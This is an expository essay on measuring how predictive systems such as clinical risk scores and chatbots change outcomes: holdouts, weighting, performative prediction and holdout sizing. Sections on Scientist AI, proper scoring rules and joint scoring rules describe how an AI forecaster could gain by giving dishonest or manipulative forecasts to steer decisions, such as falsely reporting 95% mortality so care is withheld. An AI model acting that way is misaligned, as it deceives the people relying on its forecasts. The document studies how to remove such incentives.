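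In the Census simulations, adding noise, giving the score squared terms and rounding its output each allowed the fitted model to predict outcomes under a new system as well as a model trained on that system's own data. With 5,000 records, the error grew as the new system's answers moved further from the old ones, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend changing a system in small steps. However, they generated the outcomes from additive equations, so the simulations show how the method performs when its assumptions are true but don't measure how often that is the case.

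Even a perfect estimate of *r* covers only answers that the system might give. Those don't include silence, so *f* is still known only up to a constant, as with added noise.

### Asking doctors before they see the score

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, try to recover *f* directly. They treat the world with the system and the world without it as two domains, and ask what carries over from one to the other. Outcomes from before the launch give *f* for that time, but populations drift, and a hospital that wants to update its score needs *f* for today's patients. Boeken and colleagues prove that contexts and outcomes from one domain alone can't determine *f* in the other.

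Their solution is to record what the answer changes on its way to the outcome. Let *Z* stand for the doctor's action, plus anything that affects both the action and the outcome. If the outcome depends on the system only through *Z*, then

*f*(*x*) = sum over *z* of P(*Z* = *z* | *X* = *x*, no answer) × E[*Y* | *X* = *x*, *Z* = *z*, answer]

To estimate the first factor, the software asks the doctor what they would do, stores the reply, and only then reveals the score, so every patient still benefits from it. The second factor comes from ordinary records. The analyst fits a model of the outcome given *x* and *z* to those records, uses it to predict each patient's outcome under the doctor's intended action, and then fits a second model that predicts those outcomes from *x*.

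We can use the same idea to test a system before it launches. One doctor sees the score and writes down a treatment, while another treats the patient without seeing the score.

Boeken and colleagues simulated patients whose doctors act whenever the predicted risk is above 50%, and acting removes the risk entirely. The event rate was about 1 in 2 without the system and 1 in 33 with it. Naive retraining brought it back to 1 in 2, while retraining with the formula kept it at 1 in 20. The method also predicted in advance that the launch would lower the event rate by about 0.47 and that naive retraining would raise it by about the same amount.

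Real doctors often have information that the records lack, but the simulated doctors had none. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 500 had a warning sign that the records omitted, and combining the doctors' intentions with the recorded outcomes gave 10% instead of the true 22%. Recording the sign would help only if doctors with the score had left some of those 500 patients untreated. If they had left 50 untreated, and 20 of those 50 had the event, the formula would return the correct 22%.

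Doctors' intentions are more informative when the hospital records them for each patient. In the example, the score changed the treatment of 400 patients. The other 600 got the treatment their doctors had intended, so if the score acts only through treatment, their outcomes would have been the same without it. They had 60 events. The 400 could have had anywhere from 0 to 400 events without the score, so *f* lies between 6% and 46%. The width of this range equals the share of decisions that the score changed. If a score changes 3% of decisions, the range is only 3 percentage points wide, with no assumption about what doctors see.

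This calculation assumes that doctors would have done what they said. A doctor who knows a score is coming may give the first question less thought than a real decision, and committing to a plan may make another doctor less willing to follow the score.

### Treating clinicians' choices as the coin

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, also target the outcome under each treatment. Their example is an algorithm that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, the clinician decides whether to schedule a follow-up appointment for five days after discharge. Feng and colleagues want to notice quickly when the algorithm's predictions stop being reliable.

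Inverse propensity weighting can work without deliberate randomization. In a preliminary phase, the hospital estimates how often clinicians schedule follow-up for each kind of patient, then uses these estimates as the propensities. This requires clinicians to sometimes choose each treatment for every kind of patient, and to have no unrecorded reasons for their choice. Feng and colleagues warn that the first condition is more likely to fail when the algorithm is more accurate. The hospital can't verify the second condition from its records.

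They also propose a check that needs no weights. It looks for groups of patients whose predictions are more extreme than their outcomes under the treatment they received. The check still assumes that clinicians have no unrecorded reasons for their treatment choices, but it doesn't require those choices to vary.

Feng and colleagues compared three kinds of check, each with ordinary records and with randomly assigned treatment. In the simulations, the risk of readmission rose after the first 500 patients. They set each check that corrected for clinicians' choices to raise a false alarm at most 10% of the time over 4,000 patients. With random assignment, the checks detected the change sooner if it affected patients with follow-up appointments, but later if it affected those without. Clinicians left most patients without follow-up, so ordinary records held more information about that group. Of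 the checks that corrected for clinicians' choices, the one without weights was consistently the most powerful, and it worked about equally well with either kind of data.

Ordinary records seem good enough for that purpose, as long as clinicians have no unrecorded reasons for their decisions, as the underlying causal model assumes. The results don't carry over directly to *f*. A hospital that knows the risk with and without follow-up must still find out how often its clinicians would schedule follow-up without a prediction, and that again means asking them.

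### Shocks that pass through the system

A platform that adjusts its answers continually may supply its own variation. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, study how much a platform's recommendations change what people consume. They assume that each week follows two rules:

consumption = effect of last week's consumption + effect of last week's recommendations + shock

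recommendations = response to this week's consumption + carry-over from last week's recommendations

The second rule can be entirely deterministic, because the variation comes from shocks to consumption, such as a jump in the price of Bitcoin that leads people to watch cryptocurrency videos.

Suppose two viewers watch the same videos this week, but one watched many more about cryptocurrency last week. The platform smooths its recommendations over time, so it still recommends more cryptocurrency videos to that viewer. If the two viewers differ next week, the recommendations must be the cause, because this week's viewing was the same. Cheng and colleagues prove that the analyst needs shocks in two successive periods. The first makes past recommendations differ between people, and the second makes it possible for people with different past recommendations to consume the same things now. With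 only one shock, the effect may be impossible to recover unless all relationships are linear and the analyst observes a longer history. The platform must also be responsive enough for the shocks to affect its recommendations.

The argument depends on last week's viewing having no lasting effect of its own. If an old interest in cryptocurrency persists without showing in this week's viewing, the method attributes its effect to the recommendations. The assumption looks riskier in medicine. Two patients with the same blood pressure today but different readings last year will get different risk scores if the score uses both readings, but developers include last year's reading because it helps predict the outcome.

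Adjusting for more history would make the assumption safer, but comparable cases then run out. Cheng and colleagues show this with data on avocado prices and sales in American regions from 2015 to 2018, treating price as the equivalent of the platform's action. They sorted prices and sales into only two levels each and adjusted for between one and nine past periods of sales. The table gives the share of the data for which no comparable case had the price in question.

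| Past periods adjusted for | High price | Low price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 4.6% | 0% |
| 7 | 15.1% | 9.0% |
| 9 | 25.9% | 19.7% |

With one past period, estimated sales are about 15% lower at the high price. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a short history avoids the lack of overlap while still describing reality well. The evidence that it describes reality well is weak, because they measured bias by re-estimating the effect on resampled data. This can reveal instability, but not whether the older history contained a real cause that the model left out.

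### Keeping consequences out of training

Another design, motivated by concern about an AI system's incentives, does not depend on withholding. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes Scientist AI, a system built around a predictor that estimates how probable a statement is, given a fixed dataset and a prior (the probabilities assigned before seeing any data). The paper gives requirements and theoretical arguments for such a predictor but reports no trained system.

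Scientist AI treats each prediction it releases as an intervention, a variable that someone sets from outside. The predictor can therefore answer questions about what would follow from releasing a given prediction. The actual consequences never affect the current training run. Developers must not reward the predictor for them or use them to choose between versions of it. If developers later observe the consequences, they may add them to a larger dataset for a future run, as ordinary observations.

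The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to manipulate people because it gets rewards only for hidden answers. The Scientist AI predictor gets no reward for any deployed answer, so its answers don't have to be hidden to remove that incentive.

Bengio and colleagues formalize the idea as consequence invariance. Roughly, if two possible futures share the same past and are equally probable under the prior, swapping them must make no difference to training. They illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. The published prediction sets the probability of a step to the right, anywhere between 25% and 75%. Every prediction in that range is correct once published, so accuracy alone wouldn't stop a predictor from steering the marker to +5. But a predictor that treats left and right symmetrically must pull the marker towards −5 as strongly as towards +5. The symmetry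 does not rule out a pull towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

The design also gives the predictor a well-defined target. When answers affect outcomes, the correct answer can be unclear, since each answer may bring about a different outcome. But with a fixed dataset and prior, every question about what would follow from a given answer has exactly one correct probability. The system has to choose among several self-consistent answers only when it decides what to release.

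One of those questions is what would happen if the system gave no answer. Scientist AI has a safety check that compares the predicted probability of harm if it releases an answer with the probability if it gives none, which is a comparison of *g* with *f*. The check is only as good as the predictor's causal model of what answers do, and that model has to be learned from the data. Bengio and colleagues require the data to become fully informative in the long run, but acknowledge that their theorems don't show whether a finite dataset is informative enough. They suggest creating toy situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the data. That would be a deliberate experiment, and it might not reveal much about how doctors respond to a risk score.

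### Two models that fit the same logs

Suppose the system now answers all 10,000 health questions, including the 2,000 high-risk ones. It tells every high-risk asker to see a doctor today, and the logs show that all of them do. Admission rates are 10% for high-risk askers and 5% for the rest. Two causal models fit these data equally well. In model A, high-risk askers see a doctor because of the advice, and treatment cuts their admission risk from 60% to 10%. In model B, their symptoms would have led them to see a doctor the same day even without the advice.

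| Admission rate | Logs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk, answered | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Low-risk, answered | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| High-risk, no answer | No cases | 60% | 10% |
| Low-risk, no answer | No cases | 5% | 5% |
| Everyone, no answer | No cases | 16% | 6% |

Both models assign the same probability to every record in the logs, including who saw a doctor, so a million more records of the same kind would not favour either. A Bayesian predictor that started with equal probability on each model would therefore keep those probabilities, and would put high-risk askers' risk without an answer at 35%, halfway between 60% and 10%. This estimate reflects the uncertainty and is much better than a confident 10%, but it comes entirely from the prior.

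Suppose the system withholds its answer from 10 high-risk askers chosen at random. Each admission among them is six times as probable under model A as under model B, and each non-admission is 2.25 times as probable under B. If 6 of the 10 are admitted, the odds become about 1,800 to 1 in favour of A. If only 1 is admitted, they become about 250 to 1 in favour of B. With 20 withheld answers, choosing the model that fits better would be right more than 99% of the time. If A is true, withholding those 20 answers would also cause about 10 extra admissions. Models that differ less than these two take more withheld answers to tell apart.

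Other evidence could settle the matter without withholding any answers. An earlier randomized trial of a telephone advice line might show how often such people see a doctor unprompted. Scientist AI could use that trial, because Bengio and colleagues assume that the mechanisms behind future events also operated in the past. This may be the best argument for modelling, since general medical knowledge is extensive and a holdout alone doesn't use it. But the trial would still rely on someone else's deliberate randomization, and the analyst would have to assume that people respond to a chatbot as they did to a telephone line.

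### Randomness that nobody planned

Defenders of modelling can reply that real logs are rarely as uniform as these. Servers fail, hospitals adopt a system at different times, and many systems send an alert only above a cutoff. Each of these leaves some people without an answer, so nobody has to withhold one deliberately.

An outage is the closest to a coin flip, if its timing has nothing to do with the patients. But systems tend to fail under heavy load, and busy days may bring a different mix of people. In the example, if 30% of askers during outages are high-risk instead of 20%, the admission rate without answers appears to be 21.5% under model A, when the true figure is 16%. Weighting can correct this if the records identify the high-risk askers, but not if nobody recorded the difference. One outage that affects 200 people is also much less informative than 200 separate draws, because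 those people share the same day, staff and disruption.

Cutoffs give more dependable estimates, but for a narrower range of cases. Suppose a hospital sends an alert when a mother's risk score is 20% or more, and at that cutoff the alert lowers the event rate from 20% to 8%. The hospital learns *f* directly for everyone below the cutoff and can estimate it at the cutoff. Mothers whose risk is 60% without an alert and 2% with one all receive the alert, so the hospital observes only the 2%. Assuming that the alert lowers everyone's risk by 12 points would put these mothers' risk without an alert at 14% rather than 60%. If the hospital has moved its cutoff over the years, it can estimate *f* at each cutoff it has used, provided the population has not changed in the meantime.

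In a staggered launch, the hospitals still waiting for the system serve as a comparison group. Early adopters may differ from the others, but the analyst can partly allow for this by comparing changes over time instead of levels. The comparison group disappears when the last hospital adopts the system. A launch can therefore support the first update of a score, but later updates need *f* for a population that has since drifted. Launching the second version in stages doesn't help, because the hospitals waiting for it are still getting answers from the first.

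How useful unplanned randomness is depends on how precisely the analyst needs to know *f*. An outage that affected 20 high-risk askers would distinguish models A and B almost as well as randomly withholding 20 answers, because a busy day is unlikely to raise the admission rate from 10% to 60%. It would be little help in detecting whether the overall no-answer rate had drifted from 16% to 18%, because the mix of patients on busy days could shift the estimate by more than that.

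## The case for predicting the world with the answers in it

Withholding answers, adding noise and modelling the influence all estimate *f*, the outcome without the answer. A driver who looks up a traffic forecast has little use for *f*. She will share the road with thousands of people who have seen the same forecast, and she wants to know how long the trip will take once they have reacted to it. Like the manager planning next month's beds, she needs *g*, the outcome with the answers in use. Withholding answers to estimate *f* would give some people worse service in order to describe a situation she will never face.

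*g* depends on the answers, so a new model changes the thing it predicts. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces this problem back to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to a public forecast and may make it false. But in 1954 Herbert Simon, and also Grunberg and Modigliani, showed that if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, at least one forecast equals the outcome that follows from publishing it.

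### Stable and optimal predictions

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, turned this idea into a theory of machine learning. They write *D*(*m*) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results from deploying a model *m*. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it helps to produce:

PR(*m*) = E[loss(*Z*, *m*)], where *Z* is a case and its outcome drawn from *D*(*m*)

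A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that this model produces. Retraining a stable model on that data returns the same model, so the developers can stop retraining.

Suppose a patient's risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated, and the chance of treatment equals the predicted risk *p*. The actual risk is then

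(1 − *p*) × 0.5 + *p* × 0.1 = 0.5 − 0.4*p*

A stable prediction satisfies *p* = 0.5 − 0.4*p*, which gives *p* = 0.5/1.4, or about 36%. Starting from 50%, repeated retraining quickly approaches this value, with successive predictions of 30%, 38%, 35% and 36%.

The optimal prediction under squared error is 39%, although the actual risk is then 34%. This is less truthful than predicting 36%, but its expected squared error is slightly lower (0.228 against 0.230) because it pushes the risk further from 50%, where outcomes are hardest to predict. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when predictions have little influence and the loss is well behaved. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the two can be far apart in general, and propose ways to minimize the performative risk directly.

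Retraining is certain to converge on a single stable model if

sensitivity × smoothness / curvature < 1

Sensitivity is how far the data can move per unit of change in the model. Smoothness limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, and curvature is how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best value. For a single prediction under squared error, smoothness and curvature cancel, so the sensitivity alone determines how fast retraining converges. It is 0.4 in the example, so each round of retraining leaves 40% of the previous distance from the stable value. Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any of the conditions is dropped. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports results for retraining language models that are in line with this theory.

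### When no stable prediction exists

Medical decisions often violate the condition on sensitivity. If a patient's risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated, and doctors treat whenever the score is above 20%, no score matches the risk that results. Repeated retraining makes the score alternate between 50% and 10%. Jumps in risk like the one at 20% are common wherever people act on a threshold, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026).

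Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, avoid the problem by choosing at random among several models. In the example, the system could give a quarter of such patients a score of 20% and the rest a score just above that. Doctors would then treat the three quarters with the higher score, and the overall event rate would be 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50% = 20%. No single score would fit the pooled records better, so the mixture is stable.

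Farina and Perdomo prove that a stable mixture can always be found if the loss is convex, no matter how predictions affect outcomes. The number of deployments needed is roughly proportional to the number of model parameters times the logarithm of one over the permitted error. Halving the error therefore adds some deployments, whereas earlier methods multiplied the total. This is a large improvement for a social media platform that can deploy a few dozen models a year, but a hospital that updates its score once a year might still need decades.

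This theory also leads to randomization. If the hospital logs which score each patient received, it can also use the records behind the stable 20% to work out the 10% risk with treatment and the 50% risk without it. An operator who has to randomize for stability may as well use the records to measure influence too.

### What an accurate 36% hides

A doctor who reads a stable score of 36% learns how often such patients fall ill under current practice, but not that treatment would cut the risk from 50% to 10%. Among 1,000 such patients, doctors treat 357, and 357 of the 1,000 fall ill, whereas only 100 would if doctors treated everyone.

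Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, whose similar example settled at 30%, object to stable scores for this reason. They add that the stable score does not depend on the treatment's price or harms, so doctors would still leave many of these patients untreated even if the treatment were free and harmless.

Perdomo's later work strengthens the case for predicting *g* but also shows its limits. He proves that if predictions may be randomized, a developer can always find ones that match the outcomes they lead to, even when outcomes change abruptly in response. In many cases this takes no more data or computation than ordinary prediction. But he also shows that such predictions can be perfectly calibrated and still have the highest performative risk of any available. They may explain none of the variation in outcomes, even though other predictions would have made the outcomes much easier to foresee.

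A defender of performative prediction can reply that accuracy was the wrong loss to minimize, since the framework allows any loss, including one that counts illnesses. With that loss, the optimal score in the example would be 100%, because it gets every patient treated. But only 10% of them would fall ill, and doctors who noticed that the score was badly wrong might stop acting on it, in which case the assumed link between score and treatment would no longer hold.

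### Good discrimination from a harmful model

A model's accuracy is also a poor guide to whether using it does any good. Van Amsterdam and colleagues, who gave the example of the cancer centre that withdraws radiotherapy from the patients it would help most, work out when a model can predict accurately and still do harm. They consider two groups of patients. Before the model arrives, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, doctors treat only the group with the higher predicted probability of the outcome. The model is harmful if either group does worse than before, and self-fulfilling if its AUROC, the measure of how well it ranks patients, stays the same or rises.

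Suppose the cancer centre has equal numbers of patients with slow-growing and fast-growing tumours. With radiotherapy, 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survive six months. Without it, survival in the fast group drops to 20%. When the centre stops treating the fast group, average survival falls from 50% to 40%, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

Only one group's treatment changes, so a wider gap between the groups means that either the better-off group is doing better or the worse-off group is doing worse, depending on the earlier policy.

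| Whom doctors treat with the model | Whom they treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if treatment helps patients with good and poor prognoses alike, a model used to reserve it for those with good prognoses is always self-fulfilling, however well it discriminated before deployment. In their numerical experiments, the AUROC of harmful models rose by more than 0.1 even without extreme treatment effects.

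Monitoring can go wrong in the other direction too. In the earlier example of 10,000 health questions, the answers help only the high-risk askers and so bring their admission rate closer to everyone else's. A classifier that separates the two groups has an AUROC of 0.83 if nobody gets an answer and 0.57 if everyone does. An operator who withdrew the system because of that drop would cause 1,000 extra admissions for every 10,000 questions.

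The table applies only to this simplified setting, and van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend it for checking past deployments, not for planning new ones. They want hospitals to monitor treatment decisions and patient outcomes, whereas guidance from American and European drug regulators focuses on predictive performance. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is risky because other things change at the same time. They argue that the best test is a trial that gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model. Such a trial compares *g* with *f*, so even someone who only wants to predict *g* needs an estimate of *f* to show that the predictions do no harm.

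### Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy

When several forecasts would come true, the choice between them can matter more than their accuracy. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run seems likely, so a forecast of *p* leads to a run with probability

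*p* − 1.5 × (*p* − 0.1) × (*p* − 0.6) × (*p* − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all come true. Retraining moves the forecast towards 10% if it starts below 60%, and towards 90% if it starts above. The bank's survival may therefore depend on which forecast someone happened to publish first.

A forecaster who is paid for accuracy and understands this effect would choose none of the three forecasts and would instead announce that a run is certain. Under squared error, the expected penalty is 0.09 for a forecast of either 10% or 90%, and 0.24 for 60%. Announcing certainty makes a run 94.6% likely, so the forecast still exaggerates the probability, but its expected penalty is 0.054, the lowest possible.

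Squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest forecasts get the best expected score when forecasts cannot affect outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when forecasts can affect outcomes, every strictly proper rule can reward dishonesty, even if only one honest forecast exists. Under mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never honest. In 948 random examples with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the probabilities that resulted from it.

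Better scoring rules help only partly. If an event has two possible outcomes and forecasts have limited influence on it, some scoring rule will bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as we like. But the penalty for the same error then varies enormously, and might be millions of dollars near 67% and a few cents near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap between the best-scoring forecast and an honest one arbitrarily small.

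Oesterheld and colleagues instead favour training the forecaster as repeated retraining does, by adjusting each forecast to past outcomes without rewarding the forecaster for changing them. This training produces honest forecasts where it converges, and it does not reward the system for choosing one self-fulfilling forecast over another. Scientist AI follows a similar principle by keeping the consequences of its answers out of training. But the choice between forecasting a 10% and a 90% risk of a bank run should not depend on where training starts either, so someone still has to compare the honest forecasts and decide which to publish.

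### Asking what each response would lead to

A forecast usually affects the outcome through somebody's decision, so a forecaster can remove most of that influence by giving a separate forecast for each possible decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care when predicted mortality is above 70%. For one type of patient, mortality is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast comes true, and the one with the best expected score is exactly 70%. The patient then gets no extra care, which is the worse result.

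The unit could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, and choose the action with the lower mortality. The honest forecasts are 20% with extra care and 90% without. But a single forecaster can still gain by lying, because the unit can score only the forecast for the action it takes. The expected squared error is 0.16 for the honest forecast with extra care and 0.09 for the one without. If the forecaster claims that mortality with extra care would be 95%, the unit withholds the care and the forecaster gets the smaller penalty. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent such manipulation when there is one forecaster and the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best.

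Hudson's solution makes two or more forecasters compete. With two, each forecaster's score is the other's penalty minus its own. Steering the unit towards a more predictable action no longer improves a forecaster's score, because it lowers both penalties equally. The unit also acts on the most favourable forecast for each action. If one forecaster falsely claims 95% and the other honestly reports 20%, the patient gets extra care, and their expected penalties are 0.72 and 0.16 respectively. Hudson proves that the decision-maker then takes the truly best action in every equilibrium, and that among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones achieve this.

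In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained models with and without this competition. Without it, the models became better at predicting the outcome of whichever action was chosen, but worse at predicting outcomes across all actions. The decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With competition, both kinds of accuracy kept rising and the decision-maker did better.

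The simulation is a toy model, and the proof assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities. Competition removes a reason to lie, but forecasters may still lack the knowledge they need. If a hospital always gives such patients extra care, its records don't show what happens without that care, and two forecasters trained on those records could make the same wrong guess. The incentive to be honest is also weak for actions the hospital never takes, since nobody can check those forecasts. Hudson shows that choosing at random among the acceptable actions strengthens this incentive. The hospital would then be running a small experiment, like a holdout that randomizes treatments instead of answers.

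### Which decisions need which forecast

A useful forecast should include everyone's reaction except the one the reader is still deciding on. The driver's own choice of route hardly affects the traffic, so she needs *g*. An insurer that sets aside money for next year's claims also needs *g*. *g* is also enough to choose between two versions of a system, provided each has its own estimate.

For a doctor deciding whether to prescribe aspirin, *f* is more useful than *g*, because the score affects the patient mainly through the prescription. Separate forecasts with and without aspirin are even more useful, and van Amsterdam and colleagues also recommend them, but they require either a trial of the treatment or records of every reason doctors had for prescribing it.

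Deciding whether to keep a system at all requires both *f* and *g*. Performative risk is not enough because, as Boeken and colleagues point out, the framework compares deployed models with one another and leaves out the case in which nobody deploys one. For the 10,000 health questions, *g* averages 6%, so a hospital can expect 600 admissions. The hospital can learn that the answers are preventing another 1,000 only by comparing *g* with *f*, which averages 16%.

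## How many withheld answers are enough

To compare *g* with *f*, a hospital has to withhold some answers, and each withheld answer may leave someone worse off. The number it needs depends on what it wants to learn. About a thousand are often enough to estimate an average outcome, but fitting a new risk score can take ten times as many.

### Estimating an average

Suppose the system withholds answers from everyone with the same probability. Estimating an event rate *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, then takes about

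*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

withheld cases. In the example of the 10,000 health questions, 16% of askers would enter hospital without an answer. Estimating that rate to within 2 percentage points takes about 1,300 withheld cases, and to within 1 point about 5,200. The size of the system hardly matters. The same 1,300 cases are 13% of 10,000 questions but only 0.13% of a million.

Rare outcomes need far more withheld cases. If the rate is near 0.1%, estimating it to within 0.05 percentage points takes about 15,000 cases, and that margin is still half the rate. The number of events limits the precision, and 15,000 cases produce only about 15 events. For any rare outcome, a margin of 50% of the rate takes about 15 events, 20% takes about 100, and 10% takes about 400. With as few as 15 events the formula is only approximate, and a more exact calculation gives an interval from 0.06%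 to 0.16%.

To measure how much the answers help, the analyst compares withheld with delivered cases, so both groups contribute error. If outcomes are equally variable in the two groups, and the system withholds a share *h* of *T* answers, the variance of the estimated difference is proportional to

1 / (*T* × *h* × (1 − *h*))

An even split needs the fewest cases in total. The table gives the numbers smaller holdouts need for the same precision, as multiples of the even-split numbers.

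| Share withheld | Total cases | Withheld cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 0.63 |
| 5% | 5.3 | 0.53 |
| 1% | 25 | 0.51 |

A system with many users should choose a small holdout, which nearly halves the number of people who go without an answer compared with an even split. Cutting the holdout from 5% to 1% barely lowers that number further and makes the test take nearly five times as long. A small clinic may have to withhold a larger share of answers or wait years for a result.

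### The size that does the least harm

A margin of 2 points is an arbitrary target. When the purpose is to fit a new score, the hospital can instead choose the holdout that minimizes the total harm to everyone. A larger holdout deprives more people of the current score but makes the next score more accurate for everyone else. Suppose *N* people pass through the system, withholding costs *c* per person, and the harm from an inaccurate score falls with the square root of the holdout size:

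total cost = *c* × *n* + (*N* − *n*) × *k* / √*n*

Setting the derivative with respect to *n* to zero, and treating *N* − *n* as roughly *N*, gives

best *n* ≈ (*k* × *N* / 2*c*) to the power 2/3

With *c* = 1 and *k* = 4, the formula gives about 740 people out of 10,000, slightly below the exact minimum of about 770. For a million people, the number is about 16,000, so the best share falls from nearly 8% to 1.6% as the system grows.

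The square root is appropriate if harm is proportional to the size of the error. If harm is proportional to the squared error, it falls as *k*/*n* instead, and the best size is

best *n* ≈ √(*k* × *N* / *c*)

Squared error is the more natural choice for a doctor who treats above a threshold, for the same reason as with small added noise. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assume it in their theorem on holdout size. Under that theorem, the best holdout size grows as the square root of *N* when the updating schedule is fixed. If the hospital also updates more often as *N* grows, the best size per update grows only as the cube root of *N*. The number of updates grows at the same rate, so the total number of withheld scores grows as *N* to the power 2/3.

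The hospital network in the earlier example withheld 2,000 of 100,000 scores, and about 60 preventable events occurred. If the number of events missed by the new score is inversely proportional to the number of scores withheld, withholding about 1,400 would minimize the total, at 56. Withholding either 700 or 2,800 would raise it to 70. Because withholding 700 too few does as much damage as withholding 1,400 too many, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring on the high side.

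Even with the best holdout size, a hospital with 10,000 patients does better keeping the outdated score. The best holdout has about 450 patients, and 17 preventable events occur, compared with 10 under the outdated score. But choosing the best size lowers the population at which updating becomes worthwhile from 50,000 to a little over 30,000.

### The recommendation for ASPRE

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply this reasoning to the pre-eclampsia score. They imagine a population of 5 million with 80,000 new pregnancies a year, and a score that analysts refit every five years, so *N* is 400,000. Doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women with the highest estimated risk. Without the score, doctors following existing guidelines would find only about 20% of future cases in that tenth. The calculation takes aspirin to cut the risk by 63%. (A sentence in the paper implies a cut of 37%, but the arithmetic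 uses 63%.)

The best holdout size is estimated at 12,684 pregnancies, with a 90% confidence interval from 10,811 to 14,556. The recommended size is about 12,000, or 3% of the total. Pre-eclampsia is expected in 2.35% of the holdout and 2.03% of the women who get the new score. The holdout would therefore have about 41 more cases than if its members had received that score, compared with some 8,200 cases in the whole population over five years.

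The confidence interval covers uncertainty about the inputs but not about the assumptions. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues had no access to the original ASPRE data, so they used synthetic data resembling it to estimate how accuracy improves with sample size. They also counted early and late pre-eclampsia alike. The exact size matters little, though. A second method, which assumes less about the shape of the cost curve, gave 13,313 pregnancies and 13 fewer expected cases. Under that method, any given size between about 9,200 and 17,600 had at least a 10% chance of doing better still.

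The refitting schedule matters more. By the square-root rule, refitting every year would require withholding about 5,700 scores each time, or 28,000 over five years. A hospital should refit that often only if its population drifts quickly enough to justify withholding that many scores.

Other hospitals can repeat the calculation using records from their last holdout. Those records let them estimate the event rate among patients without a score, and they can fit scores to subsets of the records to see how accuracy depends on sample size. *OptHoldoutSize*, by Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, is free software for the remaining steps. The hardest input to estimate is how much harm a given error does. Measuring it directly would mean deliberately giving some patients a worse score, which Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call ethically tenuous, so most hospitals would have to rely on expert judgment.

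### Why a hospital may need more

The 1,300 withheld cases estimate a single average across all risk groups. Estimating the rate in each group to within 2 percentage points would take about 460 low-risk cases and 2,300 high-risk cases, which is more than the 2,000 high-risk cases among the 10,000 questions. A model can use data from similar groups to help estimate each group's rate, so a score that covers hundreds of kinds of patient doesn't need thousands of withheld cases for each. But those estimates can be wrong if the groups are less similar than the model assumes.

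Older holdouts become less useful as the no-answer rate drifts. Suppose the hospital withholds 1,300 answers a year and the no-answer rate rises by 1 point a year. This year's holdout alone has a typical error of 1.0 point. Adding last year's cases reduces the error to 0.9, because the benefit of a larger sample slightly outweighs the bias from older data. Adding a third year raises it to 1.2. If the hospital withheld ten times as many answers, adding even one earlier year would increase the error. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out that even knowing last period's *f* perfectly would not reveal how *f* has changed since.

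Very small withholding probabilities make estimates less precise because they produce large weights. The designer who withheld answers to 5% of the high-risk questions and 20% of the low-risk ones withheld 1,700 in total, and plain IPW still had a margin of about 3 points. Reducing it to 2 points with the same probabilities would take about 25,000 questions and 4,200 withheld answers. If a safety committee cut the high-risk probability to 1%, 80 more of the 2,000 high-risk askers would get answers, but the margin would grow to 7 points.

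### Getting more from each withheld answer

A good outcome model reduces the number of withheld answers needed, because the analyst no longer has to learn from the holdout what the model already predicts. With a model that correctly gives 60% for high-risk and 5% for low-risk askers, about 870 withheld cases give the same 2-point margin as 1,300 without it. The reduction nearly disappears for rare outcomes. Suppose an event happens to 0.1% of people, and half of all events occur among the tenth of people a model ranks highest. Even this useful model reduces the required holdout by only about 0.2%, because each person's outcome is still almost entirely unpredictable.

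The designer can also withhold more often where it is informative and less often where it is harmful. Let *σ*(*x*) be the standard deviation of the no-answer outcome among cases of kind *x*, and *c*(*x*) the cost of withholding one answer from them. For a given precision, the total cost is lowest when

*e*(*x*) is proportional to *σ*(*x*) / √*c*(*x*)

The formula assumes a good outcome model. If the cost is the same for everyone, it reduces to a rule the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, in which each group's sample is proportional to its size times its standard deviation.

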